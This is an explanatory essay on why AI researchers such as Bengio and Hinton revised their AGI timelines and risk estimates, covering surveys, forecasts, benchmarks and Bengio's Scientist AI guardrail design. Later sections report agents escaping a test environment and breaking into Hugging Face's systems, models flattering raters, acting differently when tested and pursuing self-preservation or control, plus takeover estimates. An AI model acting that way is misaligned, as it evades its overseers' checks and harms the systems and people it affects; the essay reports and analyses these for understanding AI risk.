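The headline date is the point at which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. If half the field gave HLMI a 90% chance within 20 years and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50% and the headline would be "an even chance within 20 years", although nobody believes that. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalyses the 2023 answers. He pools the questions about tasks and occupations and recommends reporting two points instead of one, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance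 by 2103. This is a more honest summary, but a 55-year range is not much use for planning.

The risk estimates are also inconsistent. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a higher median probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction by AI of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered each version of the question, and AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 gap, because the two versions received 1,321 and 661 answers. The more specific version probably got higher estimates because it made the danger easier to imagine.

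Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to this way of framing the questions. Grace and colleagues themselves cite evidence that framing can affect answers. In one study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events. The effect may be much smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities, but "5%" still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

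### Who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. To limit this bias, the invitations had described the subject only vaguely and offered $50. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, and her colleagues looked for signs that non-response had changed the results much and found none. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have made the method seem weaker than it is.

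The dates could also be skewed by who takes part in the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the dates too early. But the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, so their staff are probably under-represented, which would make the dates too late.

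A bias that stayed the same would matter less when comparing surveys, but the samples changed. The 2023 survey added four venues to the original two. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest, but that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these people to including only them, that would explain just 11 years of the 13-year shift. The evidence that opinion really changed is weaker for the small differences between 2023 and 2024, because the response rate fell by a third and a slightly different mix of people could have been enough to move the median risk estimate.

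### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran no survey between August 2022 and October 2023, so its surveys cannot show when in those 14 months researchers changed their views. Other people had recorded forecasts, with dates, more often.

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a contest in August 2021 in which forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual score for June 2022 was 50.3%.

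Google had achieved this with Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on technical writing. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. With one attempt per problem, it still solved about a third, far more than the forecasters had expected. Models improved less than predicted at resisting deliberately altered images. But MATH tested the step-by-step reasoning that many researchers thought language models lacked, so anyone who followed the contest had a reason to reconsider five months before ChatGPT.

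In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it an even chance of arriving by around 2050. In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved that date up to about 2040. She had seen faster progress than she expected in some areas and no clear sign that scaling was failing. Part of the ten-year shift came from a somewhat looser definition, because she now thought AI that could automate research would be enough.

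Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives a more continuous record. One of its questions asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system, which must, among other things, pass as human for two hours before judges trying to expose it as a machine and assemble a model car. The median forecast was roughly the mid-2050s in early 2022, 2040 shortly before ChatGPT, and the early 2030s soon after GPT-4. About 15 of the roughly 25 years of change came before ChatGPT. The rest came within a few months, so the forecasters also treated the new models as new information.

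These forecasters were updating their timelines by the summer of 2022, but most AI researchers moved later. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, and Minerva appeared while the AI Impacts survey was still open, yet the survey's date for HLMI was almost the same as in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) had also found no shift towards shorter timelines. It surveyed researchers in late 2019, using a slightly different definition of human-level AI, and they gave an even chance of reaching it by 2060. Among a small group who had also taken the 2016 survey, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change too uncertain to mean much.

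### The forecasts so far

AI has since advanced very quickly on work that researchers can measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling roughly every five months. METR later cut its recent estimates by up to 20%. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a model at 16 hours or more, though METR considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours.

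In mathematics, the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after Epoch had corrected the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by about 2045. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, but if even a few of the best pass review, AI will have reached that milestone almost two decades before the forecast date.

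Forecasters still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project announced in the title of its November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would happen in 2027 after all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as its median expert's date for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the two groups disagree about more than definitions, since it would be surprising if AI took over its own development in 2027 and then needed another 23 years to meet that standard.

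Researchers disagree on whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22% said AGI already existed and 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll had only 103 respondents, and its definition of AGI, a machine that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, is broad enough to allow either answer.

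The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system has changed much less than the debate around it. In July 2026 the median date was October 2032, close to where it had stood soon after GPT-4. It probably moved so little over three years of rapid progress because the forecasters had already expected that pace.

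## What the researchers who changed their minds did next, 2023 to 2026

Hinton and Bengio have spent more than three years acting on their new views. This is better evidence of how firmly they hold those views than a survey answer, which takes almost no effort to give. It doesn't show that they are right, since people also devote themselves to false beliefs, and both men gained a large audience along with the extra work.

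### Bengio's testimony, the international report and LawZero

In July 2023 Bengio asked the US Senate to require developers of powerful AI to obtain licences, which would make them test their systems and allow independent audits. He also wanted much more safety research, and secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to prepare defences against AI that had escaped human control.

That November, after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, Britain chose Bengio to chair a scientific review of AI's risks. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with about 100 contributing experts. The report summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought loss of control over AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly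 unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio had a firm opinion on the question, but he put his name to a report that left it open.

Bengio then founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, which launched on 3 June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). It started with $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about $214 million). He also handed over his role as scientific director of Mila, the institute he had built up over decades. Unlike signing a letter, these decisions committed years of his career to the belief that the danger is real and that research can reduce it.

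### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would predict what happens in the world without having goals of its own. Bengio thinks today's agents pick up hidden goals in training. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, his blog post from September 2026, explains that models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then reward the models for finishing tasks and pleasing human raters. Flattery is a familiar result, because a flattering answer often scores better than a true one. Bengio expects more capable systems to act as if they wanted to stay in operation and gain control, because both help with almost any task. Hinton makes the same argument about sub-goals.

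*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design. The first stage turns the training material into statements that are either true or false, and separates what people claim from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The system records as a fact that the company said so, and treats the product's safety as a separate question. If somebody writes "I don't want to die", the system should try to explain why a person would write that, rather than learn to want the same thing.

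In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement *y* is in a context *x*. Its target is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), where *P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ)

*P*₀ stands for the probabilities before any evidence, and *D*ₙ for the *n* labelled observations. Suppose that 10% of products are unsafe, and that companies describe all safe products and 95% of unsafe ones as safe. If a company says its product is safe, the chance that it is unsafe is still 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.9), or 9.5%, so the assurance is very weak evidence. If an independent laboratory passes every safe product but only 20% of unsafe ones, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. A chatbot that imitates company statements would learn to repeat the assurance, whereas the Predictor should learn how reliable it is.

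For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely they are and averages over them. This resembles the separate world model and inference network that Bengio and Hu proposed in March 2023. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan for Scientist AI may use GFlowNets, the method Bengio's group had developed for such inference networks. GPT-4 had weakened Bengio's case that reasoning required such a design, and he now defends a similar one mainly because he thinks it would be safer.

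The third stage is an ordinary program that consults the Predictor and decides what to release. It can also act as a guardrail for someone else's agent. Say an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the agent goes ahead, *p*ₐ, and if nothing happens, *p*₀. The program blocks the action if

log(*p*ₐ / (1 − *p*ₐ)) − log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) > α

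where α is a limit that people set in advance. If the patch raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, and a limit of 1 would block it. If the risk only rises to 0.2%, the left side is about 0.7 and the patch goes through.

Unlike an agent, which chooses outputs for their effects, the Predictor is supposed to ignore the effects of its outputs. A system that forecasts bank failures, for example, could start a run on a bank by predicting that the bank will fail. If developers reward the system whenever its forecasts come true, it may learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero would train the Predictor only on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happened after it gave an answer would feed back into its training. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.

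### What the proof leaves out

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a Predictor with a hidden agenda would have to underestimate harm on many connected questions to get a catastrophe past the guardrail. If that took 30 errors, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻³⁰. Nothing in the training would push the Predictor towards that combination of errors.

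But errors often have a common cause. If the data contain nothing about a new kind of weapon, the Predictor could underestimate the danger on all 30 questions, even without an agenda. The theorem does not cover this, because it measures safety against the best conclusion from the available data, not against the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that it excludes unintended errors caused by too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. Such shared errors are the main technical objection to relying on Scientist AI as a guardrail, because it would have to judge plans made by very capable agents, and past data may be least informative about those plans.

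The theorem also does not show that anyone can build the system. The first stage is only a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm, and the rest works only if the labels are reliable. People could also use an honest Predictor to cause harm. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carry out each answer. Bengio made the same point about Auto-GPT in 2023, and he and his colleagues accept that their guarantees do not rule out such use.

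### More hopeful and still alarmed

Bengio has become more confident that a solution exists. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year. He said he had felt desperate in 2023 because he had no idea how to fix the problem. He admitted that few people who worry about catastrophe share this confidence. He also runs the laboratory that is developing the fix, so his optimism deserves the same caution as his 2023 remark that researchers could be close to a breakthrough.

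His public warnings have not softened, however. In October 2025 he predicted major risks from AI within five to ten years and said that even a 1% chance of extinction was unacceptable, according to Fortune. That means 2030 to 2035, which is within the range he gave in 2023 for human-level AI, though "major risks" is a less precise prediction. In a September 2026 interview, carried in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compared the problem to nuclear weapons and called for treaties. The headline is a little stronger than his words, since in the quotation he was describing what the companies say. On 24 November, CBS News quoted him again in the headline *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

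Bengio can think a safe design is possible and still doubt that companies will adopt it in time. He told Goldman that he hoped to finish in "a reasonable number of years", before the agents companies are building become powerful enough to cause terrible problems.

### Hinton the campaigner

Hinton had never been interested in policy, but in a documentary he calls warning people about AI his "main mission", according to TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*. He also says in the film that he has a duty to use up his reputation for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. In October 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, and he used his banquet speech to ask for research on how to stop machines from wanting to take control. The prize honoured his research from the 1980s, but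 it also gave his forecasts a larger audience.

Hinton's policy proposals have changed more than his timeline. In May 2023 he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wanted development to continue, with comparable resources for safety, Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. He has since called it "foolish" to keep building such systems before people know how to live with them (CNN, quoted in Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*).

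He also wants a regulator like the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would make companies prove a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The FDA had refused to approve it, so the United States largely escaped the disaster. But a drug trial tests one substance for a stated use, whereas people use a general model for almost anything. Some models, unlike drugs, can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

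Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. He gave it on BBC radio in December 2024, having previously said 10%, according to Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 % lidstvo vymře*. The estimate is well below the "50 per cent" he gave Lazarus in 2023, so he did not simply become more pessimistic each year. It is also close to the typical answer in the latest survey of AI researchers.

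Jensen Huang, a founder of the chip company Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that a figure of 10% was "not grounded on science" (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). Hinton replied that he was not predicting extinction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Common Dreams, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*). Hinton was explaining why a 10% risk would matter, but Huang had asked where the number came from, and Hinton has no model behind it. In August he had told a conference that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). The number is best read as a statement of how seriously he takes the risk, and using it in calculations would be misleading.

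### Mother and baby

Hinton later turned his example of the baby that controls its mother into a proposal that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about people even once it could overpower them. He says in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother", and expects technology company heads to dislike the idea.

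A machine able to rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. Hinton answers that most mothers would not switch off their concern for their children, even if doing so made life easier, because they know the children would suffer. That is a good answer for a system that really cares about people, but the same reasoning applies to one that cares about the wrong thing. If developers get the instinct slightly wrong, the machine will protect the flawed version just as firmly, so they would have to succeed on the first try.

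Nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into AI. Evolution had millions of years to shape maternal care, and mothers still sometimes neglect their children. Parents also overrule children for their own good, for example by taking scissors away from a toddler, but adults might not want a machine to decide what is good for them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped start the boom in image recognition, objected to Hinton's proposal in 2025 because she wants AI to preserve people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Egan reported that at the conference in August 2026 she also criticised "doomerism", but told the audience that AI can do harm in the wrong hands.

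Hinton and Bengio now favour almost opposite designs. Bengio wants the central system to have no goals, while Hinton wants a system with a goal so strong that the system would never give it up. Hinton's idea is closer to LeCun's proposed guardrail objectives, and it too would need somebody to define the objective. In October 2026 Hinton called for countries to work together on making AI benevolent, since none of them wants AI to escape control anywhere, according to World Journal's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」*. This is a sensible reason to expect even rivals to cooperate on safety, provided they can share safety work without also sharing ways to make AI more powerful.

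### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a harmful plan that nobody asked for and get past the barriers around them, but not that they sought power for its own sake or that people could not stop them. The test measured hacking ability, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training with human feedback, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or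 aim to take over completely (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Hinton told the Guardian in November that the intrusion was like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and that a "Chernobyl" would follow that year or the next. He meant something like an attack that cuts off electricity or stops the financial system for a week (Portfolio, *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól*, 2026). This prediction can be tested sooner than his estimate for the next 30 years, because it will be wrong if no such event has happened by the end of 2027.

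In the same interview he said he was not a "doomer", though humanity might have been better off without AI. He added, "My gut is that we're still in control", according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He also supports a plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for compulsory testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models.

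### Eighteen months

Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. A foundation that Hinton co-founded runs the series. Christiano told the audience that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he stressed that any number was subjective and expected companies to go more slowly.

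He saw the matter as urgent because AI might soon do most of the work of improving AI. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. In a year, the share that AI completed acceptably had risen from less than 2% to about 40%. Over two months, he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds, though he called the data weak.

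On 11 November Hinton said that he had been the one scaring people by telling them that machines might overtake us within ten years, but that in Christiano's lectures "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called terrifying. A post quoted by Freedom Bunker claimed that Christiano had convinced him, but Hinton's words show only that he took the warning seriously enough to pass it on. "Might" also covers a wide range of probabilities. In September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, so his figure for 18 months was presumably in between, which is alarming for such an event but is not a forecast that it will happen.

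Two days later Hinton addressed the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin, at their first summit on AI. The Irish premier, Micheál Martin, said afterwards that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, mentioned the comparison with testing medicines (LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*). But the conversation soon turned to Ukraine, and Latvia's prime minister had said on arrival that there were more important things to discuss, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*, which relays a Politico report. The leaders agreed to return to AI in February 2027. They also heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who wanted more investment, and von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its technological independence.

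### A joint warning and some quieter moves

In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio also put their names to a paper about an intelligence explosion, along with senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It warns that such an explosion could badly weaken the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government, Antena 3 reports. Gebru and her co-authors had criticized the pause letter for leaving out the concentration of power, among other harms, so the two camps have moved closer on this point.

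Whether an explosion happens depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose the first round of improvement takes *T* months, and each later round takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, even an endless series of rounds would take only

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … = *T* / (1 − *r*)

If *T* is 12 months, the total is two years when *r* is 0.5 and ten years when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit and there is no runaway progress. Faster AI researchers lower *r*, while harder problems and a shortage of chips raise it. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano concedes that machine learning research is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power.

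Less famous researchers also moved into safety work, including Julian Michael at Scale AI and Sam Bowman at Anthropic. Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT, so he was not reacting to it. These moves are weaker evidence of fear than the founding of LawZero, because the jobs were also interesting and well paid.

### Influence on laws and companies

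Hinton and Bengio have had much more success at getting a hearing than at getting laws passed. Congress did not create the licences that Bengio asked for. In 2024 both men supported a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes". The EU has an AI law, but the Commission proposed it in 2021, before either man raised the alarm. Bengio's clearest contribution to regulation was chairing one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they are following the law.

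Their influence on companies is even harder to trace. The Straits Times noted that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to set up a standards body. They did so after the intrusion into Hugging Face and public resignations by employees, either of which could have been reason enough. Bengio told Goldman that many leaders of AI companies share his concerns but believe they can do good only if they stay at the frontier. If he is right, convincing them of the danger will not by itself make them slow down.

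## Why views moved at ChatGPT rather than at GPT-3

OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter raised no alarm about it. All three spoke out in 2023. The reason may be that the newer models could do much more. But far more people could also use them, and they received much more publicity, so it helps to measure the gains in ability separately.

### Four models on the same tests

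Few tests cover every model from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but three come close. MMLU consists of four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, so guessing scores 25%. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, scored by running the model's code to see whether it works. The third is the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, which most law graduates have to pass before they can practise.

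| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 70.0% | – | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 48.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 34.2% | 45.1% | 49.2% | 75.7% |

OpenAI published the later MMLU and HumanEval scores in its report on GPT-4. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, reported GPT-3's score on that test. GPT-3's zero on HumanEval comes from OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model for writing code. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave every model the same practice bar exam in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024).

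On MMLU and HumanEval, most of the improvement came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which had finished training by early 2022. By October 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2% on MMLU, and a method that had GPT-3.5 write tests for its own programs had reached 65.8% on HumanEval, almost as high as GPT-4's later score. Someone who followed the literature closely could have seen much of this progress before ChatGPT came out.

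ChatGPT did only slightly better on the bar exam than text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model most like it. It got about eight more of the 200 questions right, and did worse in three of the seven subjects. GPT-4 got about 53 more right than ChatGPT and beat the average human candidate, who scores 68%. The comparison is less informative about what customers could have used earlier in 2022, because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT. The model that Katz and colleagues call GPT-3 was a later version tuned to follow instructions, and the original might have done worse.

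GPT-4's most famous result was its score of 298 out of 400 on the whole bar exam, which OpenAI put at around the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that this percentile is roughly right only when GPT-4 is compared with February candidates, most of whom have already failed the exam in July. He put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded.

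GPT-4 would still have passed, since 270 points is enough in nearly all the states that use the exam. But anyone who took the March 2023 headline to mean that GPT-4 was better than nine in ten lawyers overestimated it, and the correction came almost a year later.

Other results partly support Bengio, who thought that GPT-4 had become better at reasoning but named no problem it had solved. On the American school exam in calculus, GPT-3.5 got the lowest of five grades and GPT-4 the second highest. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 57% and GPT-4 scored 92%, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some of that benchmark's practice problems. Both models got the same low grade in English literature. So GPT-4, rather than ChatGPT, brought large gains in some of the subjects Bengio cared about.

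### Abilities behind a poor interface

Exam scores do not show whether a model will do what a user asks. OpenAI's contractors had preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the smaller model almost certainly held no more knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues published an example in which a user shows GPT-3 a short program and asks what one of its lists is for. GPT-3 continues the text with four multiple-choice options, as in an exam. When they repeated the question, GPT-3 answered it only about half the time.

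Which model users prefer thus depends on how often each attempts the task, as well as on how good its attempts are. Suppose GPT-3 attempts 40% of requests and does well on three-quarters of those, so that 30% of its responses are useful. A small tuned model that attempts 95% of requests and does well on only 45% of those gives a useful response 43% of the time. Users would reasonably prefer the small model, but they would be wrong to conclude that GPT-3 was less capable.

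*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives some support for this reading. It tuned models of five sizes to follow instructions, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the tuning. Tuning improved the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. If tuning taught general skills from scratch, the small models should have improved too. More probably, it helps a model use what it has already learned, and the small models had learned less. They may also have used up their limited capacity on the training tasks, which is the explanation the paper suggests.

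People who knew GPT-3 well could work around much of the problem. Two of OpenAI's researchers spent an hour each looking for the best text to put in front of a request. The contractors preferred the tuned model of the same size to GPT-3 85% of the time without this text and 71% of the time with it, so the text more than halved the odds in the tuned model's favour. This suggests that a newcomer who typed in a few plain questions in 2020 would have seriously underestimated GPT-3.

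The tuned model could still answer a nonsensical question as if it made sense. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Hofstadter's absurd questions would probably have produced similar answers from this model, so GPT-3's interface does not fully explain the failures he found.

On 5,214 prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models, raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. Raters had preferred the tuned model to plain GPT-3 by a larger margin, 85%, even though GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on exams. The comparison is rough because the prompts and raters differed, but for everyday requests, training a model to follow instructions seems to have mattered more than making it smarter. Most people first used a model with that training when they tried ChatGPT,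 which may explain why it impressed them so much.

### From a waiting list to 100 million users

For most of the time that Ouyang and colleagues were working on InstructGPT, OpenAI chose GPT-3's users from a waiting list. The list began with OpenAI employees, which Ouyang and colleagues say biased the pool of users towards their own networks. OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. After that, a researcher in most rich countries could open an account. The remaining obstacles were the cost, an interface meant for developers, and not knowing that GPT-3 was worth the trouble.

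ChatGPT was free and looked like a messaging app. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, a newsletter essay, observes that people stopped seeing a prompt as text for the model to complete and began to see it as a question. The program still predicted one token at a time, but tuning had changed which tokens it was likely to produce, so the essay is only partly right to claim that the underlying process had not changed at all.

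Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, cite reports that ChatGPT drew more than a million sign-ups within six days. Sources disagree about where the better-known figure of 100 million users came from and how long ChatGPT took to reach it. Katz and colleagues give 100 days, whereas Cybernetic Forests gives two months and attributes the claim to OpenAI. The figure came from analysts at the bank UBS, who estimated in early February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. They used web traffic data from Similarweb, which can count a person with a phone and a laptop twice. OpenAI announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

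OpenAI reported tens of thousands of GPT-3 developers in March 2021. Even half of the UBS figure would be hundreds of times that number. Access therefore grew far more than ability between the last GPT-3.5 model and ChatGPT.

Media attention is harder to measure from researchers' memories, but they agree that it increased. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she had spoken to a journalist perhaps once or twice before ChatGPT. Afterwards she appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Liam Dugan was in the second year of his doctorate when interviewers began asking him where the technology was going. He says he answered confidently, though he didn't know. Some of the other expert opinion in the news that year was presumably just as poorly founded.

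### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to the claim that scaling is enough to reach human-level AI. She then sees a result that she considers five times likelier if the claim is true, say 50% likely if it is true and 10% likely if it is false. Her new belief should be

*P*(claim | result) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

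Over the next few weeks, she sees the same result on television and hears about it from her colleagues and her dentist. The repetition begins to feel like a lot of new evidence. If she applies the factor of five again, her belief rises from 36% to about 74%. But it should stay at 36%, because people would have talked about the result just as much whether or not scaling was enough.

A colleague's opinion can still add something if he has run his own tests. If she thinks he is one and a half times as likely to be impressed when the claim is true as when it is false, her belief should rise to about 45%.

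A sudden jump from 10% to 74% can also be correct. Suppose she ignored GPT-3 in 2020 and now considers both GPT-3 and GPT-4. If each result favours the claim by five to one and the two are independent, she should move to 74%. The results overlap, because anyone who has seen GPT-3 work should expect a larger version to work a little better, whatever they think of the claim, so the right figure is probably somewhat lower. Someone who sees only her old and new beliefs cannot tell whether she is catching up on evidence she had ignored or counting one result twice.

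### Four explanations

There are at least four possible explanations for why researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT rather than after GPT-3. Each predicts different people changing their minds and giving different reasons.

| Explanation | Who should move, and when | What they should cite |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities | Experienced users as well as newcomers, after the models that improved most | Tasks that earlier models failed |
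| First-hand use | Each person soon after first using a capable model, whatever the year | Their own trials |
| Delayed attention | People who already had the evidence, once the subject was hard to avoid | Results and arguments from before ChatGPT |
| Respected colleagues | People who know or admire somebody who has already moved | That person's arguments and numbers |

Most AI researchers did not change their views during 2022, even though models improved greatly that year on mathematics and general knowledge, so new abilities alone do not explain the timing. Forecasters who followed the models' scores did change their views that year. New abilities better explain the changes in spring 2023, because GPT-4 was a large step and Bengio had published reasons to doubt that such a step would come so easily.

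They don't easily explain why Bengio's opinion of ChatGPT rose in the month or two after its release, before GPT-4 came out. Longer use could account for the change, since each new question he asked tested the chatbot a little further. The growing excitement around him could also account for it. Bengio suspected that he was biased, but he doesn't say which of his conclusions might have been affected.

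People with early access to GPT-3 provide a better test, because they used a capable model two years before the publicity around ChatGPT. Using the model apparently persuaded more people than reading about it. Christopher Callison-Burch and Christopher Potts both changed their minds in 2020 after trying it on problems of their own choosing. Many of their colleagues took longer, although they knew about GPT-3. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, recalls that everyone in the field had just read the GPT-3 paper and was gossiping about it. Yet few respondents to the 2022 survey of NLP researchers agreed that scaling would be enough.

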